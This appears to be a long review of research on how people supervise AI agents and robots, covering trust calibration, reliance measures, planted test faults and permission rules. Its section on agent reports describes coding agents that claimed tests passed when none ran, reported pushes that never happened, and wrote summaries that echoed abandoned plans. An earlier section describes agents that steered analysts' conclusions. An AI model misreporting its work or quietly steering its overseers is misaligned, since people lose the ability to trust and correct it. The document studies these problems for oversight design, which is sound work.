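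But those numbers depended on the four earlier choices. If one set of choices yields an estimated gain of 5% and another yields 2%, an analyst who applies the threshold honestly will recommend expansion in one case and not in the other, whatever the agent advises at the end. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme solely from which way the agents leaned on the four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A supervisor who controls only the final yes or no may therefore have less control than it appears, because the forecasts in a plan already depend on the planner's choices.

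Afterwards, 52% of the analysts who answered the questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, in some cases nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most could accurately recall which decisions they had made. The experiment cannot show whether the agent had persuaded them, so that the arguments had become their own, or whether they had gone along with it and borrowed a justification later.

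Some organisations ask supervisors to write down why they approved a plan. A fluent justification is weak evidence of an independent check if the supervisor can get it from the proposal. A view written down before the supervisor sees the recommendation would be better evidence, and the researchers propose this as one remedy. They also suggest that agents present the arguments for both options and that organisations decide in advance which choices must stay with a person.

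The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong enough to measure, and they used only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that mentions both options without favoring either would presumably influence people less. But everyday preferences are not random. If many teams use the same model, its preferences could push all their analyses in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

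The agent may well have been useful, too. According to Mediafax, another 11 analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The researchers caution against attributing these differences to the agent, because those who worked alone had less experience on average. But a supervisor who responded to the 86% figure by ignoring agents altogether could end up with worse analyses.

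A wrong suggestion can do more damage when the person would otherwise have admitted to not knowing. TecnoAndroid describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, on 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. Far fewer did so when they saw an AI's suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

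A supervisor's equivalent of answering "I don't know" is to ask a question or hold the plan. If a confident proposal makes these options feel less available, supervisors will use them less, even when the screen offers them. The experiments exaggerate the likely harm, because every suggestion in them was wrong and a system like that would not stay in use for long.

### What an agent's report leaves out

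When a software agent finishes a task, it usually writes a message about what it did. Many users look at little else, so this message shapes their trust in the agent's next plan. The same language model that chose the actions also writes the message, whereas a robot's telemetry comes from instruments and is shown on a display that engineers designed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The software around the agent automatically logs each action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The researchers took the agent's last message in each session as its report, split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to a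 logged action.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers gave another language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed kinds that were correct with the share of actual kinds that were listed. Reports from sessions in which developers later changed or removed the agent's code were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete, so a sparse report is a weak sign that something went wrong.

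Both figures understate how informative the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to only one action, so four claims could cover at most 4/59 of the log, or about 7%, even if one of them was "I updated all the tests" and accurately described twenty edits. The score for the reconstructed lists has the same weakness. A perfectly accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or about 0.13, and the median in the study was 0.14. If a session contained several requests, the last message may also have described only the final one.

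The method also treats all actions alike, although most supervisors need to know about a deleted folder but not about every file the agent opened. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and the study does not give the share of those that appeared in the reports. That share would matter much more to a supervisor than the 9.4%.

False claims are a greater danger than missing ones. A person checked 99 claims against the logs and found no supporting action for 63. One report stated that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The 99 claims came from those that simple matching rules could not place, so 63 in 99 is not the error rate for reports in general.

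In the same check, the language model that had judged these claims agreed with the human only 56% of the time, and most of its mistakes favoured the agent. It found support for 66 of the 99 claims, while the human found support for 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's judgments. A supervisor who uses one model to check another's report should expect similar leniency until someone has tested the checker.

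### When the work departs from the plan

The study also found that agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, so developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan are often mistaken. Some agents wrote both a formal task list and a prose plan, and the two overlapped little. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plan came after the agent had read the code. Approving the task list therefore gives a supervisor limited control over the steps that follow.

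An agent can depart from its plan without being at fault. If it planned to edit one file but finds the bug in another, it should not edit the first. How far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether developers later changed its code. A departure matters more when the supervisor approved the plan because of its limits, for example because it left a live database alone. Going outside those limits is then a fault even if the code is good.

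Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether reports hide such departures. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types and calculated

repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

where "fits" means that the steps occur in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, and then reports that it fixed the bug and that the tests passed. Both steps in the report fit the plan and only one fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

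The median index across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). When an agent had abandoned most of its plan, its report tended to look more like the plan than what it had done.

Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. That does not explain the whole result, because the index could have stayed at or below zero in the sessions with large departures, and the relationship held after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences. They do not claim that the agents intended to mislead anyone. A model with its own plan in its context may reuse the plan's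 wording when it writes a summary.

Whatever the cause of an inaccurate report, a supervisor who approved the plan and later reads only the report may see the two match in sessions where the agent did something else. Inaccurate reports also distort trust. If 90% of an agent's tasks succeed and its reports describe half of the failures as successes, the supervisor sees a success rate of 95%. In the Beta model with equal weights, trust then settles at 0.95 instead of 0.90, and more experience does not correct it because that experience comes from the same inaccurate reports.

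Showing the log is of limited help because people find logs hard to use. In interviews that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. The two researchers suggest that an interface should link each claim to the action behind it and mark any claimed result that no action verified, such as "all tests pass" when no test ran. It could also show which planned steps the agent carried out and which of its actions were never in the plan.

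Such an interface would need to be tested for its effect on operators' judgment as well as their comfort. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, published in 2026, in which participants found basic logs cumbersome to check. A display designed to help them find an agent's errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

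## Matching trust to actual reliability

A display that raises confidence more than accuracy can leave a supervisor's trust further from the machine's reliability than before. Detecting this requires comparing trust with reliability, but comparing their averages is not enough, because the averages can match even when the supervisor cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

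Lee and See describe trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability, and resolution is how much trust changes when reliability does. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to one part of the machine (functional specificity) or one period of time (temporal specificity), rather than to the machine in general.

Suppose 98% of the inspection robot's plans are sound in calm weather and 60% in storms, and one day in five is stormy. About 90% of its plans are then sound overall. A supervisor who expects 90% every day is well calibrated on average but has no resolution. With the stakes used earlier (a gain of 10 from a sound plan, a loss of 190 from a faulty one), this supervisor reads every plan and approves it if nothing looks wrong. That policy is right on calm days, but in storms it does worse than refusing every plan without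 reading it, by an average of 25.4 per plan.

Resolution can also be weak without being absent. In Lee and See's example of poor resolution, a large range of capability corresponds to only a small range of trust. For instance, the supervisor may expect 92% reliability in calm weather and 88% in storms, recognizing that storms matter but underestimating how much.

If the robot plans routes well but often misreads valve labels, a supervisor with high functional specificity approves the route quickly but checks the valve list. A supervisor with high temporal specificity trusts the robot less on a frosty morning and more again by noon, while one with low temporal specificity responds only to changes that last for months.

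### Two supervisors with the same approval rate

Suppose 90 of 100 plans are sound. Supervisor A approves 90 at random, which on average lets through nine of the ten faulty plans. Supervisor B also approves 90, of which 88 are sound and two are faulty.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 90 | 90 |
| Correct approvals, out of 90 sound plans | 81 (90%) | 88 (98%) |
| Correct refusals, out of 10 faulty plans | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
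| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0 | About 2.9 |
| Total value, before any cost of reading | −900 | +500 |

Both approval rates equal the share of sound plans, but A would have done better by refusing every plan. If B read all 100 plans and lost 1 for each, B would still have 400.

The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, shows the same difference in what the supervisors believe. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a sound plan and 0 for a faulty one, so lower is better. Suppose A gives every plan a 90% chance of being sound. B gives the approved plans 98% (88/90) and the refused ones 20% (2/10). Both are perfectly calibrated, since each number matches the share of plans in its group that turned out sound. The score breaks down as

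Brier score = *r*(1 − *r*) + calibration error − resolution

where *r* is the overall share of sound plans and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share and *r*. The term *r*(1 − *r*) is 0.09 for both supervisors, and neither has any calibration error. A's resolution is 0 and B's is about 0.054, so A scores 0.09 and B about 0.036.

An approval log alone cannot provide these figures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, makes the same point about scientists who approve an agent's results.

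B's eight correct refusals also depend on the faults being visible. The same survey describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its program's output. No full task succeeded, because the bugs were in the program's logic and many different bugs could produce the same output. The feedback became useful once it drew on the code itself. If the supervisor's screen doesn't show a plan's faults, a supervisor with better-matched trust can know how often to expect a fault, but not which plan contains it.

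### Measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Supervisor A overrelies nine times and underrelies nine times, while Supervisor B does each twice.

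These counts still do not show whether the advice changed anything. A supervisor who would have chosen the same route unaided has not relied on the robot in any way that matters. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two rates that count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's:

- Relative AI reliance: when the machine was right and the person's first answer was wrong, how often the person switched.
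- Relative self-reliance: when the person's first answer was right and the machine was wrong, how often the person stayed with it.

Suppose a supervisor picks a route for each of 100 trips before seeing the robot's choice. They agree on 70. Of the other 30, the robot is right on 20 and the supervisor on ten. The supervisor switches to the robot's route on 16 of the 20 and on six of the ten. Relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. When the robot disagrees with a correct choice, the supervisor gives up that choice more often than not. The final decisions still match the robot's on 92 of the 100 trips, so the agreement rate alone could be mistaken for a sign of healthy cooperation.

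The two rates leave out the 70 trips on which the robot and the supervisor agreed, including any on which both were wrong. This omission is serious in remote supervision because the supervisor often sees the site through the robot's own camera and will tend to share its mistakes. Estimating the rates also requires many disagreements, and with a good robot there may be only two or three cases a month in which the robot is wrong and the supervisor is right.

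People can rate their trust in a machine as well matched to its reliability and still be very poorly calibrated, because someone who overtrusts a machine will usually believe that their trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such self-ratings because it did not measure the system's performance, and it notes that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of that performance.

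### The trust gap in CRiDiT

Some researchers want software to track calibration while people work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this by subtracting one running estimate from another:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates lie between 0 and 1. A gap above a set threshold counts as overtrust, a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as undertrust, and anything in between counts as good calibration.

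Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes introduced flaws into its answers and sometimes had it correct or explain them. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated it. In the estimate of human trust, these decisions carried about 85% of the weight and the ratings carried the rest. The estimate of the machine came from the researcher's notes on each flaw or correction.

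The gap depended heavily on the starting estimates. The machine's starting value was 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general knowledge test. The participants' starting values came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in "undertrust", before the chatbot had answered any questions. The prescribed message for that state is that the system performs well in general and that people can rely on it. A supervisor who was sensibly cautious about an untried system would thus be encouraged to rely on it because of a test score.

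Timing also distorted the gap. The machine's estimate fell as soon as the researcher introduced a flaw, but the human estimate could change only after the participant had seen and rated the answer. In one legal session, the gap jumped to 0.384, then fell to 0.158 a step later, once the participant had responded. If a shore supervisor learned two weeks late that the robot had photographed the wrong valves, the same formula would correctly show two weeks of overtrust, even though the supervisor could have done nothing about it.

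Participants' trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws counted in the analysis. They may have missed these flaws, or noticed them and accepted the answer anyway because it was good enough. An estimate based mostly on acceptances cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi also set a stricter threshold for legal tasks (0.06) than for financial (0.07) or hiring tasks (0.08), because they considered legal mistakes the most serious. Even so, legal tasks crossed their threshold least often, on 64% of steps compared with 82% for financial tasks, because the gaps between the two estimates were smaller. The researchers conclude that a future version should compare the evidence behind the estimates, because the gap alone does not show which one is wrong or why.

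The gap also ignores resolution. If supervisors A and B both trust the robot at 0.90, and 90% of its plans are sound, both have a gap of zero.

### Estimating reliability when failures are rare

All these measures require an estimate of the machine's reliability, which is hard to get for a good machine because it rarely fails. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent plans contain no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, a robot has about a 5% chance of completing 100 plans without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A perfect record over 100 plans therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* plans without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

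| Plans in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 340 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The best estimate of the failure rate is lower than this limit. In the Beta model with equal weights and starting values of 1, trust after 100 successes is 101/102, or about 0.99, and a supervisor can reasonably act on that figure. The limit matters to a company that wants to be nearly certain before it lets people approve plans unread. In the earlier example, approving a plan unread made sense only if the supervisor's belief that it was sound exceeded about 0.991. To be 95% confident that the robot is that reliable, the company would need about 340 sound plans in a row. A single failure among 100 plans raises the limit on the failure rate to about 4.7%.

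Independence is hard to achieve. A hundred trips up the same dry stairs are closer to one repeated test than to a hundred different tests. The record also has to come from conditions like those of the next plan. If 90 of the 100 trips took place in calm weather and ten in storms, the failure rate in storms could still be as high as 26%. Greater resolution and specificity therefore require more data, because each division of the record by weather, task or software version leaves fewer plans in each part.

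An agent's record also depends on how many of its failures are noticed. If later checks find only 60% of them, a clean record over 100 plans is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 5%. The record is even less informative if the agent reports failures as successes.

Makers can find failures sooner by testing the robot where they expect trouble, such as on wet stairs or with worn labels, than by running months of routine trips. These tests show how the robot performs under those conditions, but not how often it will meet them.

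### Showing the machine's confidence

A supervisor can't decide whether to approve a particular plan just by knowing that the robot is right 90% of the time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of an automated aid's confidence. The aid helped thirty instructor pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft as each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of the pilots saw the display, and the others knew only the aid's overall reliability.

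Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is unusually good evidence because the study measured flying as well as opinions and its participants were experts. But the reversals are a reason for caution in applying the findings to remote plans, because a pilot feels within seconds whether a response is working and can try something else. A supervisor who has approved a plan to climb the stairs may not be able to try another if it fails.

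*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each, either unaided, with a status display that described the icing, or with a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, particularly when it came as a command. A robot that sends a finished plan for approval is more like the command display than the status display.

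A robot's confidence display needs a calibration check. If the robot attaches a confidence of 95% to 100 plans and only 80 are sound, a supervisor who believes the display will overtrust the robot. The check is hardest for plans marked 99%, because it takes hundreds of them to find out whether the figure is right. These are also the plans that supervisors are most likely to approve without reading.

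The displayed confidence is also likely to be wrong when conditions change. A planner that learned to estimate its confidence from data on dry decks may give the same 95% on ice, because nothing in that data connected ice with falling. Its designers could program it to lower its confidence when sensor readings differ from its training data, but it may not detect a difference when a lens is dirty.

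People may also ignore a correct display. In a drone simulation described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), an indicator always showed how reliable the drone's automatic inspection was. When that reliability fell sharply in a thunderstorm, participants who had only the indicator kept using automatic inspection almost as often as before. They had a few minutes' experience and never learned which inspections were correct, while McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had 28 approaches in which a bad decision could end in a stall. Okamura and Yamada suggest that with more time their participants might have learned what the indicator meant for the drone's performance.

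*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring indicators can increase workload, which is one reason researchers have turned to showing them only when they seem necessary.

### Warnings triggered by behaviour

Okamura and Yamada mainly studied a selective warning of this kind. Their participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either let the drone inspect automatically or examined the photograph themselves. The experimenters told them that people got 75% of manual inspections right. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% once the storm began.

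The method is to infer overtrust from behaviour, without asking people about trust. Someone who chooses automatic inspection presumably expects it to do better than they would, so the choice counts as overtrust if they would actually do better themselves. Choosing manual work when the machine would do better counts as undertrust. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the software warned participants only if they had also overtrusted the drone at one or both of the two previous checkpoints.

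Of 194 online participants, 116 completed enough inspections for the analysis. One group got no warnings and the other four got different kinds.

| Warning | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
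| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Every group that got warnings switched significantly towards manual inspection in the storm, but the group without warnings did not. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. Okamura and Yamada think it worked best because it referred to the choice itself, while the other warnings only signalled caution. Participants who saw the written message had significantly better sensitivity in the storm than those who saw no warning (a *d′* of 0.92 compared with 0.38), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

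The improvement seems to come from doing more inspections by hand, not from knowing which ones to do by hand. In the storm, people got about 86% of manual inspections right, and the drone was right half of the time. At those rates, overall accuracy should be about 58% when people do 22% of inspections manually and about 73% when they do 63%, very close to the observed 60% and 72%.

The participants did not rate their trust, so it is also unclear whether it changed. They may have just obeyed a message that advised against their choice. Giving some participants the same message when automatic inspection was the better option would show whether the warning makes people think or only comply. The loss of 78 participants, all of whom had flown off course, makes the comparison between groups somewhat less reliable.

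The method also depends on knowing how reliable both the machine and the person are. The experimenters knew because they had set the drone's accuracy. Warnings to supervisors cannot help with a fault nobody has discovered. If a company knows its robot is right only half the time in storms, it might do better to block the robot's storm plans than to warn supervisors about them. Warnings make more sense when the company has good but incomplete evidence and the supervisor may know something the software does not.

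The warning appeared just after the participant chose automatic inspection, so it mainly affected later checkpoints. For plan approval, the warning needs to appear earlier, so that a supervisor about to send a robot onto icy stairs sees it before the approval takes effect.

CRiDiT's standing warnings had much less effect. When the software detected overtrust, it asked participants to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. When this message was the only intervention, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The undertrust message did little better, leaving trust unchanged on 26 of 38 steps. Both messages are true of almost any system at almost any time, so they give the reader no reason to reconsider a particular answer. They would also have been on the screen most of the time, since the gap exceeded its threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. A threshold of about 0.15,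 roughly twice the highest one in use, would have cut this to half.

When the researcher had the chatbot correct an answer during overtrust, the gap between the participant's trust and the machine's estimated trustworthiness narrowed in all six cases. It narrowed because the software counts a correction as evidence that the machine is trustworthy, which raised the estimate each time. Participants had not necessarily become more careful, and in three of the six cases their trust rose too.

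### Training that includes failures

A supervisor who has only seen the robot succeed has to imagine what a bad plan looks like. Training can supply examples, such as a route through a work area or a battery forecast that ignores the cold. The 1993 flight simulation gives indirect support for this kind of training, since the routine's bad periods may have kept some participants checking.

Trainees may learn the wrong failure rate. Suppose a new supervisor starts with a trust of 0.90 in the Beta model and trains on 20 plans, five of them faulty. If successes and failures count equally, trust falls to 24/30, or 0.80. If 98% of the robot's real plans are sound, trust then takes about 150 of them to reach 0.95. If failures count five times as much as successes, trust falls to 0.48 after training, and a supervisor with so little trust may refuse the plans that would raise it.

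In a study that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues cite, people did a debugging exercise meant to reveal an AI model's weaknesses. Afterward, they relied on the model less overall but were no better at telling when to rely on it. The equivalent in remote supervision would be a supervisor who approves fewer plans without getting better at judging which ones to approve.

Training is more likely to improve resolution if it pairs each failure with a similar plan that succeeds. The trainee might see two routes across the same deck, one before and one after the maintenance crew arrives, and learn which detail makes one of them fail. The trainer also has to tell the trainee that the exercise contains far more failures than the job will.

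Lessons about a system's faults go out of date when the system changes. A supervisor trained to look for misread labels may keep checking labels after an update has fixed the label reader, and miss a new fault in the route planner. Even supervisors who know exactly what a fault looks like can stop checking for it during quiet periods.

### Planted faults

An employer can test whether a supervisor still catches faults by planting faulty plans. Natural faults are too scarce to rely on. If 2% of plans are faulty, it takes about 1,000 plans to produce 20 faults, and someone has to identify them afterwards. With planted plans, the tester already knows the right answer, as in Anthropic's test with a dangerous command.

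Planting 20 flawed plans gives only a rough measure of how often a supervisor refuses such plans. A supervisor who refuses 16 of them has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The employer also needs to check how many sound plans the supervisor refuses, because someone who refuses every plan would get a perfect score on the flawed ones.

Planting faults can lower the supervisor's trust in the robot. If an employer adds 20 deliberately faulty plans to 1,000 plans that already contain 20 faulty ones, the share of faulty plans nearly doubles, to 3.9%. A supervisor who doesn't know about the planted faults will blame the robot for all 40. In the Beta model, with failures counting five times as much as successes, trust would settle at about 0.83 instead of 0.91. With the stakes used earlier, that is low enough for the supervisor to refuse every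 plan unread. Telling the supervisor about each planted fault right after they answer avoids most of this harm and provides the quick feedback that remote work usually lacks.

The software also has to block any faulty plan planted as a test from reaching the robot, even if the operator approves it, because carrying it out could cause a real accident.

Planted faulty plans test supervisors only on the kinds of fault that the designers thought of. Supervisors may also learn to recognise these plans by some irrelevant sign, such as a route that is too obviously bad, and their results will then overstate how well they catch real faults. After a software update or a move to another platform, the robot may no longer make the errors that the old planted plans imitate. The employer then needs new ones, ideally based on recent failures and near misses.

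### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Herdağdelen and colleagues proposed that people write down their own view before an agent gives its recommendation, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested much the same for supervisors. Before opening the robot's plan, the supervisor on shore might look at the map, the weather and the crew schedule and choose a route, or at least decide whether the upper deck is safe today. This provides the first answer needed to measure relative reliance. It also lets the supervisor see a disagreement with the robot, whose route they might otherwise have found reasonable without considering another.

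Forming an opinion first offers operators limited protection against an agent's influence. In the experiment with 50 analysts, those who had already chosen an option switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one. Some influence may also begin before any recommendation appears. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues cite a large experiment in which people who regarded an AI as an authority on what would happen restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even after its predictions had failed. Hiding the recommendation for a minute would not remove that kind of effect.

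People may also make the opposite error and defend their first answer simply because it is theirs. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on the AI system. Writing down a first answer might make it harder for them to accept a better plan.

The main cost is time, since the supervisor now does part of the planner's job. Suppose that judging first raises the share of faults the supervisor catches from 60% to 80%, but costs 3 instead of 1. With *p* as the belief that the plan is sound, the average value is

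10*p* − 0.2 × 190 × (1 − *p*) − 3 = 48*p* − 41

Ordinary reading was worth 86*p* − 77. Judging first is then the best choice for beliefs between about 0.854 and 0.947, ordinary reading is best from there to 0.991, and approving unread is best above that. The figures for catching faults are invented, but in general the extra effort of judging first should be worthwhile for plans about which the supervisor has real doubts and a waste of time for routine ones. When the supervisor has no information beyond what the robot provides, the first answer is only a guess, and the method adds delay without any benefit.

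### When the system changes

A long good record can keep a supervisor's trust too high after a machine changes. Suppose 490 of a robot's first 500 plans were sound, and an update then lowers its reliability from 98% to 80%. A supervisor who gives every past plan equal weight would need to see about 450 more plans, about 90 of them faulty, before trust fell below 0.895. Below that level, the best choice is to refuse plans without reading them.

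A supervisor who considers only the last 50 plans would reach the same point after about 24 plans. But even a perfect record over 50 plans is consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, so this supervisor could never be confident enough to approve serious plans unread, and would mistake two or three unlucky failures for a decline. The best length of memory therefore depends on whether the machine's reliability is stable or changing.

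Knowing when the machine changed helps a supervisor more than any choice about how much of its past record to count. If the makers announce each update, the supervisor can keep the old record for the parts that stayed the same and start a new one for the parts that changed. For example, a new label reader is no reason to doubt the robot's balance. This approach applies functional and temporal specificity, and it works only if the makers know which parts an update affects. A change to the language model inside a software agent can alter almost everything the agent does, in which case the old record is at best a starting point.

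Moving the same robot to another platform raises a similar problem, even without an update. Designers can easily choose a poor starting estimate, as happened with the CRiDiT prototype, whose estimate came from a general test that had little to do with hiring or employment law. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or leaving the calibration state undefined until enough evidence has accumulated. While the state is undefined, the supervisor has to read every plan or keep the first trips short and harmless.

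### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol illustrate their criticism of trust calibration with a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a storm approaching. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one and recommends it. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability perfectly, but the tool was used to find the shortest path, which was not necessarily what the hiker needed.

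They separate three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as left or right. The next is the choice of a strategy for deciding, and the highest is the question of what the goals and alternatives are. Following a recommendation is delegation, which is one strategy. Others include fixed rules, routines and small, reversible steps. When researchers measure only whether people accept a recommendation, they have already chosen the strategy, goals and alternatives for the participants.

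In their view, the fixed standard that calibration requires may not exist either, because people often form their preferences while they decide. An AI system can influence those preferences and so help set the standard by which people judge it.

On the platform, a rule that no robot enters a deck where people are working protects the crew however much anyone trusts the robot. The supervisor can also approve a smaller step by allowing the walk to the tower and deciding about the upper deck later. Both measures can protect the crew better than making the supervisor's trust more accurate when it is already good.

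Another alternative is for the machine to narrow the options to a well-chosen subset and leave the final choice to the person. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues cite a large study in which people and an AI system working this way did better than either did alone, without anyone having to judge when to defer. The person still has to trust that the subset contains a good option, though, and someone still has to check how often it does.

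One reply to Benk and Sokol is that the field should keep its current target and improve its mathematics. They discuss work by Ziyang Guo and colleagues that uses statistical decision theory to define good reliance, with known values for each outcome and an ideal decision maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has settled the goals and options, which is the hard part. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they concede that their own proposal is difficult to carry out. If decisions are judged by their process, the hiker's decision counts as a success as long as the process was sound, even if it led to a head injury, and most people would find that absurd.

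A supervisor often does not need to settle on a value for every outcome. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability that a plan is sound at 0.97, a sound plan gains 10, and reading the plan carries a penalty of 1 and catches 60% of faults. Reading the plan is then the best choice for any loss from a faulty plan between about 56 and 725. People who disagree widely about how bad an accident would be can still agree on what to do, provided that 0.97 is about right. If the correct probability is 0.80, reading is best only for losses between about 8 and 88, and at the earlier figure of 190 the supervisor should refuse the plan. Supervisors therefore need an accurate estimate of reliability even when the stakes are unclear, though that estimate is not enough to decide where to send the robot.

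## Choosing which plans reach the supervisor

So far, the supervisor has usually received every plan and decided how closely to read it. But people who have to answer every request start approving by habit, and machines stand idle while they wait. Designers can instead let the system carry out some plans without approval, and choose which ones based on their stakes, the system's own uncertainty, a model of the supervisor, or the output of a second automated reviewer.

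| Basis | Inputs | When the plan goes to a person | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Type of action, its target, whether anyone can undo it | The action is on a list | Harmless and dangerous cases of the same type get the same treatment |
| The system's uncertainty | Estimated chance that the plan is sound | The estimate is below a threshold | The system is confident and wrong |
| A model of the supervisor | Estimated trust and workload, the system's success rate | Asking should turn out better than going ahead, given the supervisor's likely reaction | The estimate of trust is wrong, or the trust itself is unwarranted |
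| A second reviewer | The proposed action and the user's instructions | The reviewer keeps blocking the system | The reviewer mistakes a vague instruction for permission |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might let the inspection robot photograph anything on the lower deck without asking, but require approval for stairs and for any area where people are working. The rule needs no estimate of trust or reliability, and the supervisor can predict when the robot will ask.

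Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out such rules for Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folders but must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Other modes let it do more. No mode automatically approves a recognised command to delete a critical folder, unless a user who has chosen to bypass prompts also switches off that protection.

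Fixed rules go wrong because they sort plans by type. The robot asks for approval to use the stairs on a dry day, when the supervisor always says yes, but not to cross a flat walkway covered in oil. In software, people also write exceptions that are too broad. A user who is tired of prompts might allow every Python command, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many had a rule this broad.

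More detailed rules reduce the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those changes later in the version history. Edits outside the project are checked first.

### Asking when unsure

A system can also submit a plan for approval when its confidence in that plan is too low. With the stakes used earlier, the robot could carry out any plan it rates above 0.991, the point at which it stopped being worthwhile for the supervisor to read the plan, and submit the rest. This works only if the ratings are accurate. A robot with a dirty lens may give its highest rating to the plan it should have submitted.

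Software agents already ask questions unprompted. In a study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions published in February 2026, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions did.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as a planning mode could also affect how often it asks. Complex tasks involve more choices, so even an agent with no sense of its own limits might ask more questions during them. A better test would be whether the agent asks about the tasks it would otherwise get wrong.

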